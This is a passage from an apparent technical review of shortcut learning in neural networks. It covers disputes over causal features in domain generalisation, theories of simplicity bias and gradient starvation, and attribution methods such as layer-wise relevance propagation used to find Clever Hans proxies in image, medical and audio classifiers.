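It is fairer to compare the arguably causal features with the full set, and the difference in accuracy is then small. In conference slides, Reddy and colleagues report results for the same three groups of features. Boosted decision trees were 69.9 per cent accurate in the new domain with causal features, 76.7 per cent with arguably causal features and 77.0 per cent with all features. A simple neural network scored 69.7, 73.8 and 73.3 per cent respectively. Most of the accuracy lost by using only the causal features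 therefore came from leaving out plausible causes.

### The dispute over benchmarks

Some replies to Nastl and Hardt concern which features were stable. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked at the three tasks where the causal models had fallen furthest behind. Many features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains, while for many non-causal features that relation hardly changed. They conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were hidden confounders, so the theory's assumptions did not hold.

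They also ran a simulation in which the target was *ax* + *s***b**·**r** plus noise, where *x* was the causal feature and **r** a set of non-causal ones. With *s* = 1 in both training and testing, the model with all the features outperformed the model with only *x*. When they changed *s* to −1 for testing, the model with only *x* did better. But the formula computes the target from **r** as well as from *x*, so **r** acts like a cause whose effect reverses. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of leaving out unstable features, whether or not they are causes.

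Reddy and colleagues suggest that extra features help because they carry information about a hidden confounder that differs between places, as the rules for food stamps differ between American states. In one of their simulations, the target rose with a feature within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learned that it fell, because the environments with high values of the feature had low values of the target. Adding a non-causal feature that carried information about the hidden confounder improved predictions in new environments. A proxy can therefore make a model more robust by standing in for an important unmeasured variable.

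Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) doubt that the usual benchmarks can settle the question. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they audited leading datasets for testing models under changed conditions. In most of them, models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on the new data. They argue that this happens because the datasets don't include the kind of shift that turns a helpful correlation into a harmful one. They recommend looking for natural interventions that cause such a shift, such as a pandemic.

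This risks being circular. If researchers accept only benchmarks on which unstable proxies do harm, those benchmarks can't show how often such proxies do harm in practice. The audit provides good evidence that a model can pass these tests while relying on a fragile correlation, but little evidence of how common harmful shifts are.

Averages can hide the harm too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test data of widely used benchmarks for subsets on which higher accuracy on familiar data did not bring higher accuracy. Some of the subsets they found had a recognisable theme. A search for failures will usually turn up a few by chance, so a shared theme is more persuasive than the failures alone.

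Nastl and Hardt wrote that the burden of proof was on supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where the methods succeed. Londschien and colleagues have partly done so with records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in Europe, China and the United States. They used anchor regression, which keeps all the features but penalises a model if its average error differs between environments. It improved predictions on new databases, especially those least like the training data. This supports using causal ideas to limit reliance on unstable correlations, but it doesn't show that developers should discard every feature that isn't a cause.

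Nastl and Hardt say their findings don't contradict the theory, and in their own simulations, causal features predicted better only after a strong shift. In terms of the linear example, most of their 16 tasks seem to lie above the break-even point. But those tasks use tabular data about people, so the result may not apply to an X-ray model that recognises a hospital's metal token.

A developer with some labelled cases from the new place can often find out which side of the break-even point that place is on. Kostin and colleagues studied this for linear models. If two candidate models differ in error by Δ, the number of labelled cases needed to choose between them reliably grows in proportion to 1/Δ. In the linear example, Δ is 0.31 when the correlation has vanished but only 0.04 when it has fallen to 0.5, so the developer would need about eight times as many cases under the milder shift,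 though choosing the wrong model would also do much less damage.

### The meanings of "spurious"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "spurious", which researchers use for correlations they don't want. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12 used a causal definition. The others mostly used four other criteria, often without defining the term. The table applies each meaning to the pneumonia model that recognised the token. Its counts add up to more than 287 because some papers used several meanings.

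| Meaning of "spurious" | Papers | Objection to the pneumonia model |
|---|---|---|
| Does not generalise to new data | 126 | It does badly at other hospitals |
| Is not relevant to the task | 104 | The token has nothing to do with the lungs |
| Does harm | 80 | Patients may get the wrong diagnosis |
| Is not what a human would use | 53 | No doctor would diagnose pneumonia from a token |
| Is not causal | 12 | Moving the token would not change the disease |

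The token is an easy case because it fails every criterion, but other correlations fail only some. Night-time light is a spurious predictor of the tides by the causal definition, but it generalises well. The algorithm that ranked American patients by their expected medical costs relied on correlations that held in use, and it still passed over sick people.

A storm's depth is relevant because it partly causes rain, and a human forecaster would use it too. The remaining objections are that relying on depth might not generalise, or might do harm through missed warnings and false alarms. Bell and Wang note that researchers who complain of poor generalisation rarely specify which new data they mean, and no model can work on all possible data. Anyone who objects to the rain network should therefore name the conditions under which depth would mislead it, such as a decade when deep storms turn away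 from Western Norway more often.

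## Judging how likely training is to pick the proxy

In the earlier linear example, the best model relied on the proxy because the measurement of the driver was noisy. But training can put most of the weight on a proxy even when the driver is measured perfectly, because the result depends on how training reaches a solution as well as on which solutions exist.

### A proxy three times as large

Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1, and the model receives a driver *d* = *y* and a proxy *p* = 3*y*. Either input gives the label perfectly. Logistic regression computes a score *s* = *ad* + *bp* and predicts the sign of the score. Its loss on each case is log(1 + e^(−ys)), the two-class form of *cross-entropy*, which is the usual loss for classifiers. Gradient descent then changes the weights at these rates:

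change in a ∝ 1 / (1 + e^(ys))

change in b ∝ 3 / (1 + e^(ys))

The quantity *ys* is the same for every case, so *b* grows three times as fast as *a*. If both start at zero, *b* = 3*a* at every step. The score is then *ay* + 9*ay* = 10*ay*, and the proxy supplies 90 per cent of it. If the proxy's sign later reverses, the score becomes *ay* − 9*ay* = −8*ay*, so every prediction is wrong, although the driver alone would still give the right answer.

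A proxy *c* times as large as the driver supplies *c*²/(1 + *c*²) of the score, so one three times as large supplies 90 per cent. Repetition has the same effect as size. If the model received nine copies of the proxy, each equal to *y*, they would also supply 90 per cent. Dividing every input by its standard deviation would remove the effect of size but not the effect of repetition. The background of a photograph is more like a repeated proxy, because it covers thousands of pixels.

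### Predictivity and availability

Size is one aspect of a feature's *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses this term and contrasts it with *predictivity*, the share of cases in which the feature indicates the right label.

To vary the two separately, they generated data from two noisy features. The driver's predictivity was 90 per cent, and the proxy's was the same or lower. They spread each feature over 100 inputs along its own random direction, then enlarged the proxy relative to the driver. Even an ideal classifier would use a correlated proxy to some extent, so they measured *shortcut bias*, which is how much more a network's decisions follow the proxy than the ideal classifier's do.

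When both features had a predictivity of 90 per cent, the networks relied more on the larger one. When the proxy was 64 times as large as the driver, they relied on it too much even though its predictivity was only 85 per cent. The bias grew with the number of layers in the network. It also grew when the researchers made the driver harder to recover by passing it through extra nonlinear layers before adding it to the input.

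They then tried images of a circle and a square, with each shape's colour set by one feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the bigger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds on land or water backgrounds, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Accuracy on birds with the wrong background improved when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour.

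Linear models showed little bias in the experiments with generated data, unlike in the worked case, because the features in those experiments were noisy. When each feature is wrong in some cases, there is a single best set of weights, and enlarging an input only makes its best weight smaller. In the worked case, infinitely many sets of weights classify everything correctly, so the weights the model learns depend on the path gradient descent takes.

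Hermann and colleagues also prove that very wide linear networks are unbiased, whereas networks with ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input) favour the more available of two equally predictive features. But their definition of bias concerns whether the learned function changes shape when a feature's scale changes slightly. Their linear network can learn only one function, so the shape cannot change. That function still weights equally predictive features by the square of their scale, which gives the same 90 per cent in the worked case. For ReLU networks, the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

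### Simple features and complex ones

A feature is also more available if a network can use it with a simple rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best possible use of it. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, the boundary needs four pieces.

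Researchers trained networks on 50 features, each of which could predict the label perfectly on its own. One feature was simple, with a single cutoff separating the classes. The other 49 were complex, with values in five bands that alternated between the classes. To find out which features the networks used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the cases, which removed its information about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect. The same happened with 249 complex features. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones and were 100 per cent accurate.

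The researchers found the same pattern in images of a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four kinds of image network relied entirely on the digit, although one of them was 95.4 per cent accurate from the vehicles alone.

In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label with only 95 per cent accuracy, while the complex ones, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. The networks again relied on the simple feature and scored 94 to 95 per cent on new data, so the preference lowered their accuracy even without a distribution shift. They scored 98 to nearly 100 per cent on the training data, so they must have memorised most of the cases that the simple feature misclassified.

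Shah and colleagues hypothesize that proxies in real data do so much damage because they tend to be simple. This is hard to test because there is no agreed list of the features in a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that this is why earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data. They rigorously define simplicity bias and establish it for networks with one hidden layer.

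### Why the exceptions may not correct it

In logistic regression, a case influences the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), where the *margin* *m* = *ys* measures how confidently the model gets the case right. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the proxy has brought most cases to a margin of 5, they push the driver's weight up about 1/75 as strongly as they did at the start.

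*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. It analysed a case where one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly because the common one has already shrunk the gradient.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient Starvation* that a small change in the data can make a network rely almost entirely on one feature. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes. When they shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the groups, the network used almost only the horizontal axis, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not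 change this.

Pezeshki and colleagues also prove a version of the effect for two features that interact during training. If feature 1 is stronger than feature 2, strengthening feature 1 further reduces the trained network's response to feature 2. The proof assumes two classes, a weak interaction between the features, and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly. They note that starvation can help when the dominant feature is just as reliable once the model is in use, because ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting.

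Exceptions to the proxy should counteract starvation. Suppose the proxy in the worked case has the wrong sign in a tenth of the training cases. At first, its weight still grows 2.4 times as fast as the driver's, and the model gets all the exceptions wrong. Their margins then become large and negative, so they dominate the gradient and shift weight from the proxy to the driver. With only these two inputs, logistic regression eventually relies almost entirely on the driver.

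But a model with many other inputs can use irrelevant details to memorise the cases where the proxy fails. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a linear task with a perfect driver and an enlarged, imperfect proxy. The trained model used the proxy where it worked and overfitted to the remaining cases. Its training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so training had not stalled, yet its accuracy fell below 50 per cent when the proxy's relation to the label reversed.

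They attribute this to a *max-margin bias*. When a linear model can separate the training cases, gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards the weights that give the largest margin for their overall size. A unit of weight on a proxy of size 3 adds three times as much margin as a unit on the driver. If memorising the exceptions takes little additional weight, a model that relies on the proxy can reach the same margin with smaller weights overall than one that relies on the driver.

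### A proof with a harder driver

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a case where the network cannot memorise. Every input is +1 or −1, and the label is

y = −x₁x₂

The task is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, where the label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match. Neither input predicts the label on its own. A third input, the proxy, equals the label in all but a fraction λ of cases. The remaining *d* − 3 inputs are random. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and each training step uses a new batch of cases.

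LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as *d* grows, the network's accuracy after roughly log(*d*)/η steps (where η is the learning rate) tends to 100 per cent on the cases where the proxy is right and to zero on the exceptions. Without the proxy, that would be enough training for the network to learn XOR.

The proof divides training into three phases:

1. In each hidden unit, the weight on the proxy soon takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, which lets both grow.
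2. The proxy's weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar rate, but the term that gets them started is smaller by a factor of √*d*. The proxy correlates with the label by itself, whereas neither XOR input does, so training gains much more at first from the proxy.
3. The network gets most cases right by a large margin, so their gradients shrink. This slows the growth of the proxy's weights and holds back the XOR weights, as in gradient starvation.

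The theorem requires small initial weights, a small learning rate, enough hidden units and large batches. The most restrictive assumption is that λ is much smaller than 1/log(*d*), so the share of exceptions must shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The proof does not cover datasets where this share is fixed, as it often is in real data.

For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation for a single hidden unit. In simulations with enough exceptions, the network eventually learned XOR and got the exceptions right. Some hidden units specialised in XOR and others in the proxy, so the network still contained the proxy after learning the driver.

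In the simplified calculation, the XOR weight grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

Their formula gives the times below for an XOR weight that starts at 0.01 to overtake the proxy's weight. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Share of exceptions | Time for XOR to overtake the proxy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
| 1% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 404 |

The calculation leaves out too much for the absolute times to mean much, but the ratios are informative. If exceptions fall from one case in ten to one in a thousand, the driver takes about 32 times as long to overtake the proxy. A developer who stops training when average accuracy levels off might stop well before then.

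### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, approach the question through the *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK. This function measures how much a small training step on one case changes the network's output on another. In very wide networks it stays nearly constant during training. Its eigenfunctions are then patterns of output across the data that training fits independently of each other. With squared error as the loss, the remaining error in pattern *i* after time *t* is

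error_i(t) = error_i(0) · e^(−η κ_i t)

where κ_i is the pattern's eigenvalue. A pattern with twice the eigenvalue takes half as long to learn.

Lim and colleagues work this out for linear networks and data that form clusters. Cases that follow the proxy make up the large clusters, and the exceptions make up small ones. Suppose cluster *k* contains a share π_k of the data, its centre is a distance *r_k* from the origin, and the directions to the centres are at right angles. With an average variance of σ² within the clusters, the eigenvalue and the size of the final weight for the direction towards cluster *k* are

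κ_k = σ² + π_k r_k²

w_k = π_k r_k / (σ² + π_k r_k²)

Larger clusters therefore have larger eigenvalues, and the network learns them sooner. They also keep more weight after training, but only if the clusters are spread out. For two clusters at distance 1 with 90 and 10 per cent of the data, the weights are 0.9 and 0.5 when σ² is 0.1. When σ² is 0.001, the imbalance in the data hardly affects the weights, and both are about 0.99.

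Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the max-margin bias, which can be countered by penalising large outputs so that margins stop growing. Lim and colleagues prove that, in a linear network, a very strong penalty makes the balance between features approach the one that squared error produces, and that balance still favours the larger clusters. The max-margin bias is therefore not the only cause of shortcut learning. The worked case supports this, because gradient descent on squared error would also keep the weights in the ratio 3 to 1.

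The evidence from real images is weaker. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on a set of celebrity photographs, then compared the true labels with "shortcut labels" that they built by looking at the network's predictions. The shortcut labels were more closely aligned with the leading eigenfunctions, but they matched the network's test predictions only slightly better than the true labels did, at about 83 against 82 per cent on Waterbirds and 95.3 against 95.1 per cent on the photographs. With cross-entropy on Waterbirds, the gap in alignment averaged 0.015, with a reported spread of 0.045 over five runs.

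They also report cases where the eigenvalues are a poor guide. A large cluster whose centre is close to the origin can have a small eigenvalue but end up with a large weight.

In another case, they trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats when 95 per cent of the cats and only 5 per cent of the dogs were dark. A network trained from scratch relied more on colour, but one already trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes cats and dogs, relied more on the animal. The true label also aligned better with the pretrained network's kernel. Availability therefore depends on the network's starting weights as well as on the data.

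In the third case, a network trained from scratch on a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds learned two shortcuts. It first learned to call every bird a landbird, since most were. Its final predictions followed the background more closely than the true label, even though the background was less aligned with the leading eigenfunctions. A low availability score therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut that the network learns later.

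### Warning signs before training

A developer can check for several warning signs before training. They are most informative for a network that starts from random weights, and none proves that the network will rely on the proxy.

- The proxy is simpler to use than the driver. One check is to fit a small model to the proxy alone. Geirhos and colleagues recommend looking for baselines that do surprisingly well without the intended features. For the Norwegian rain network, such a baseline could predict rain from the central pressure of the deepest low in the North Atlantic.
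- The proxy is larger in scale, or more of the inputs carry it. The comparison should use the data as the network receives them, after any rescaling. The Norwegian researchers deliberately preserved the large pressure swings along the storm track, which may have made depth more available.
- The proxy is less noisy than the available measurement of the driver.
- The proxy agrees with the target in nearly all the training cases. It helps to count the exceptions, such as deep storms that missed the coast and shallow ones that soaked it. If there are only a few dozen, a large network could memorise them.
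- The driver is missing from the inputs, as moisture is from the Norwegian maps.

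## Computing and reading attribution maps

Once a network exists, a developer can use attribution to find out which inputs contributed to its predictions. A thorough analysis has five steps:

1. Choose the output to explain.
2. Choose an attribution method, and a baseline if the method needs one.
3. Compute relevance maps for many cases, including some that the model got wrong.
4. Group the maps that look alike.
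5. Compare the relevance with where the driver and the suspected proxy lie.

### The output and the baseline

Most classifiers compute a raw score and then convert it to a probability. Explaining the raw score is usually better, because a probability close to 1 barely changes when the inputs do. A network with several outputs needs a map for each, so the Norwegian network needs seven, one per lead time. When a prediction is wrong, the map for the predicted class shows which inputs supported the mistake, and the map for the correct class shows any evidence that counted toward the right answer.

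Some methods also need a *baseline*, an input to compare the case with. For photographs this is often a black image, but black pixels then get no relevance even if they matter. For the Norwegian charts, which show departures from normal, a chart of zeros would represent average weather.

### Methods that use gradients

The gradient ∂f/∂x_i measures how much the output *f* changes when input *i* increases slightly, not how much the input contributed to the output. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) computed gradients for a network that played the video game Breakout. The gradients were largest just beside the ball, where the presence of a ball would have changed the output most.

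*Gradient times input* multiplies the gradient by the input's value:

R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

In a linear model, the gradient times the input is the weight times the input, which is exactly what the input adds to the score. In other models, it can miss a contribution. Suppose a score equals the wind until both reach 1, then stays at 1. At a wind of 2, the gradient is zero, so the wind gets no relevance even though it produced the whole score.

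*Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline *x′* to the actual input:

R_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt

In the wind example, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying this by the change in wind, 2, gives the wind a relevance of 1. The relevances always add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline.

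*Grad-CAM* is for convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of coarser grids called feature maps. Each feature map *A^k* records where the network detected a certain pattern. Grad-CAM gives each one a weight, the average of its gradient over all *Z* positions, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_uv ∂f/∂A^k_uv

map_uv = max( 0, Σ_k α_k A^k_uv )

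The result is quick to compute but coarse. In a standard ResNet with images 224 pixels wide, the last feature maps are 7 by 7, so each cell represents a square 32 pixels wide. A small label on an X-ray could blur into its surroundings in the map.

### Relevance propagation by hand

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, the method used on the Norwegian network, starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. If unit *i* has activation *a_i* and a connection of weight *w_ij* to unit *j*, its contribution is *z_ij = a_i w_ij*. Unit *j* divides its relevance among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions:

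R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / s_j ) · R_j, where s_j = Σ_i z_ij

When the contributions to a unit nearly cancel, *s_j* is close to zero and the relevances become enormous. The *epsilon rule* prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / (s_j + ε · sign(s_j)) ) · R_j

The *alpha-beta rule* handles positive and negative contributions separately, with a weight of α on the positive ones and β on the negative ones. With α = 1 and β = 0, it ignores the negative ones:

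R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij⁺ / Σ_i z_ij⁺ ) · R_j

The choice of rule can reverse the reading of a map. Take an invented network that scores the chance of heavy rain from a low's depth *d* and the wind *w* blowing onto the coast. In suitable units, *d* = 2 and *w* = 1:

h₁ = max(0, d + w) = 3

h₂ = max(0, d − w) = 1

score = 2h₁ − 3h₂ = 3

The second hidden unit, *h₂*, is active when the low is deeper than expected from the onshore wind, which may mean the storm is passing by. The network then subtracts from the score, as a good forecaster might.

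Under the basic rule, each hidden unit receives what it added to the score, 6 for *h₁* and −3 for *h₂*. Depth contributed 2 of the 3 in *h₁* and wind contributed 1, so depth gets 4 and wind gets 2. In *h₂*, depth contributed 2 and wind −1, for a total of 1, so depth gets 2 × −3 = −6 and wind gets −1 × −3 = 3. The total relevance is −2 for depth and 5 for wind, which add up to the score of 3.

With α = 1 and β = 0, *h₂* gets nothing because its contribution to the score was negative. All the relevance goes to *h₁*, which passes 2 to depth and 1 to wind.

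| Method | Depth | Onshore wind | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 rule | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline d = 0, w = 0 | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline d = 0, w = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

(An ε of 1 is far too large for a network this small, but it makes the effect visible. Some of the relevance disappears.)

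All of these are calculated correctly. If the low were slightly deeper, the score would fall, as the first two rows suggest. The last row compares a depth of 2 with no low at all, at the same wind, and the score rises from 2 to 3. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule leaves out the network's correction for storms that pass by, so its map makes depth look like the main reason for the forecast.

A similar correction might be missing from the Norwegian maps, because some layers passed back only positive contributions. Recomputing the maps with the epsilon rule would be an easy way to check.

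### Comparing relevance with places

A large object collects more relevance than a small one even if the relevance is spread evenly. Lapuschkin and colleagues corrected for this in their analysis of Breakout by computing a relative relevance:

r = (relevance on the object / total relevance) × (area of the picture / area of the object)

A tag that covers 1 per cent of a photograph and holds 20 per cent of the relevance has an *r* of 20. For photographs with boxes drawn round the objects, they also measured how much a classifier depended on the background by dividing the average positive relevance outside the boxes by the average inside. Matching relevance to tracked cyclones was a similar comparison.

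An attribution map can separate the driver from the proxy only if they are in different places, as a horse and a tag usually are. The depth of a low and the winds that steer moist air towards Norway show up in much the same part of the chart, so we can't tell from the relevance there which of them the network responded to. Separate maps for the pressure and wind inputs help a little, but the winds also carry information about the low's depth.

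### The horse tag

The best-known success of relevance maps involved PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to examine a neural network pretrained on ImageNet and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patterns in an image and feeds the summary to a linear model. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6 per cent for the neural network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

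The neural network's relevance map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map mainly highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed.

When the researchers then removed the tag from the pictures, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network. These edits showed that the Fisher vector classifier depended on the tag, which the maps had only suggested.

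Nobody can inspect thousands of maps by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis* to group them automatically:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each map to the *k* maps most similar to it, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Record the links in a matrix *W*, with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. Put each map's number of links on the diagonal of a second matrix *D*, and compute the eigenvalues of *L = D − W* (the researchers used a rescaled version of *L*).
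5. Count the eigenvalues at or near zero before the first large jump, known as the *eigengap*. If groups have no links between them, there is one zero for each group. A few links between groups make the eigenvalues slightly larger than zero.
6. Use the corresponding eigenvectors to assign each map to a group, and look at some pictures from each.

Clustering the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps gave four groups. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two had relevance on the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The neural network's maps formed a single group. Clustering the photographs themselves sorted them by scene and colour and didn't isolate the tag, which covers very few pixels.

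Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag from looking at maps, so finding it again was a check on the clustering. More impressively, the clustering revealed a fault that they had missed when they inspected the maps for all 20 classes. The neural network, which had seemed sound on horses, partly recognised aeroplanes by the edges of the picture. To make the pictures square, the researchers had padded them by repeating the pixels at the border, which gave many aeroplane pictures plain blue bands at the top and bottom. Padding with random noise instead lowered the aeroplane score sharply, and sky-blue padding raised it for pictures of other things.

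The method groups maps by where the relevance lies. The tag formed two groups merely because the pictures had different shapes, and a proxy that can appear anywhere in the picture might not form a group at all, so the method could miss it.

### Models trained without labels

Many classifiers now build on a large model that learned from images without class labels. A shortcut in that model can pass to every classifier that uses it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues extended relevance propagation to models trained without labels in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), a preprint later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). The figures below come from the preprint.

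A model of this kind has no class score to explain, so they explained similarity. The model turns an image *x* into a list of numbers Φ(*x*), and the similarity of two images is

y = Σ_k Φ_k(x) · Φ_k(x′)

They propagated each Φ_k back to the pixels of both images and multiplied the results. This assigns relevance to pairs of regions, one in each image, and shows which shared features make the model treat the images as alike.

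They applied this to PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. Two X-rays of COVID-19 patients counted as similar largely because both had text printed on them. A COVID classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an average accuracy of 88.6 per cent over the two classes, and it classified every X-ray from one of the two data sources correctly. But it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 COVID-free X-rays from the other source. That is 40 per cent, though the percentage is very uncertain with so few images.

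CLIP, a general model trained on pictures and captions, also relied on text. Its similarity score for two pictures of garbage trucks depended on a logo in the corner of both. When Kauffmann and colleagues put the logo on every picture in a truck-classification test, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. Classifiers built on two models that learned without captions lost at most 0.3 percentage points, and a network trained with labels lost 0.6. The researchers therefore blame the way CLIP learns, since text in a picture helps the model match the picture with its caption.

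The researchers found a different fault in a detector of manufacturing defects, which compares each product photo with photos of sound products. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every detector it examined was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. In this detector, the attribution map placed part of the relevance on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers shrank the photos with a better method, which smooths such detail, the detector missed 26 per cent of defects, up from 4 per cent.

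### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A test is more informative when the researchers know which proxy the model learned. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, built proxies into five image datasets. In one, the task was to predict hair colour from faces, and in the training set 90 per cent of the blond people were women and 90 per cent of the others were men. The networks trained on the five datasets had learned shortcuts, since their accuracy differed by 24 to 42 points between the best and worst subgroups.

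Achara and colleagues compare three networks on each image. One is the network under suspicion. Another learns the same task from balanced data, where the proxy no longer predicts the target. The third learns to predict the proxy itself. Each network's relevance map becomes a ranking of the cells in a grid, called *u*, *w* and *v* respectively. They then use regression to remove from *u* and *v* whatever *w* can explain, and correlate what remains:

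ρ = corr( u − û(w), v − v̂(w) )

A high ρ means the suspect network's map resembles the proxy network's in ways the intended task doesn't account for. A shortcut map shows each cell's share of this correlation, and swapping *v* and *w* gives a task map. Non-negative matrix factorisation then finds eight patterns that recur across the images, and a single image can contain several.

In one group of faces, the network got nine of the ten most typical images wrong. At least seven of the ten were blond men, who were rare in training. The researchers chose to show the groups with the most errors, so this example isn't representative, but they also tested the groups on images that weren't used to form them. The 20% of images with the highest predicted risk contained well over 20% of the errors, across all the datasets.

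They also covered 32 of the 256 cells in each image and measured the accuracy again. For a ResNet on Waterbirds, covering the cells highest on the task map reduced accuracy by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 for random cells, so the task maps had clearly highlighted the birds. Covering the cells highest on the shortcut map raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

The evidence for the shortcut maps is weaker. On Waterbirds, covering shortcut cells slightly widened the gap between subgroups instead of narrowing it. On chest X-rays, it narrowed the gap by 5.9 points for a ResNet, but covering random cells narrowed it by 5.7. Another type of network gave a better result on the X-rays. Covering shortcut cells narrowed the gap by 7.3 points, while covering random cells widened it by 23.

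The method also requires the developer to name the proxy in advance and to have balanced data. Balancing doesn't always work. On slides of lymph-node tissue, the ResNet trained on balanced data still had a gap of 28 points, so it was a poor baseline. A cell can score highly on the shortcut map because both networks ranked it *lower* than expected, so a bright cell isn't necessarily one the suspect network relied on. Achara and colleagues warn against reading the maps as causal evidence.

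### Shortcuts planted in sound

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tested a method that doesn't require the user to name the proxy. They trained five classifiers, each to recognise a different kind of sound, on clips in which a second sound always accompanied the target. In the applause training set, for example, every clip of applause also contained laughter, and no other clip did. For comparison, they trained another five classifiers on clips without the second sound.

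The classifiers were tested on clips with and without the accompanying sound to find out which shortcuts they had learned. Recall here is averaged over the target sound and all the others.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Accompanying sound in the method's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male Speech" |
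| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

The first four drops are statistically significant, so Bolaños and colleagues count those shortcuts as learned. The dog classifier did not use the clock, which made it a useful control.

Their attribution method silences random combinations of 100-millisecond pieces of a clip, records the classifier's outputs, and trains a simpler model to predict those outputs from which pieces are missing. It uses no gradients. The pieces that most affect the simpler model's predictions get the highest relevance. The researchers keep the most relevant tenth of the clip and prompt six audio-language models to describe it. A text model then looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips, and the researchers keep a description if at least three of the six models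 agree on it.

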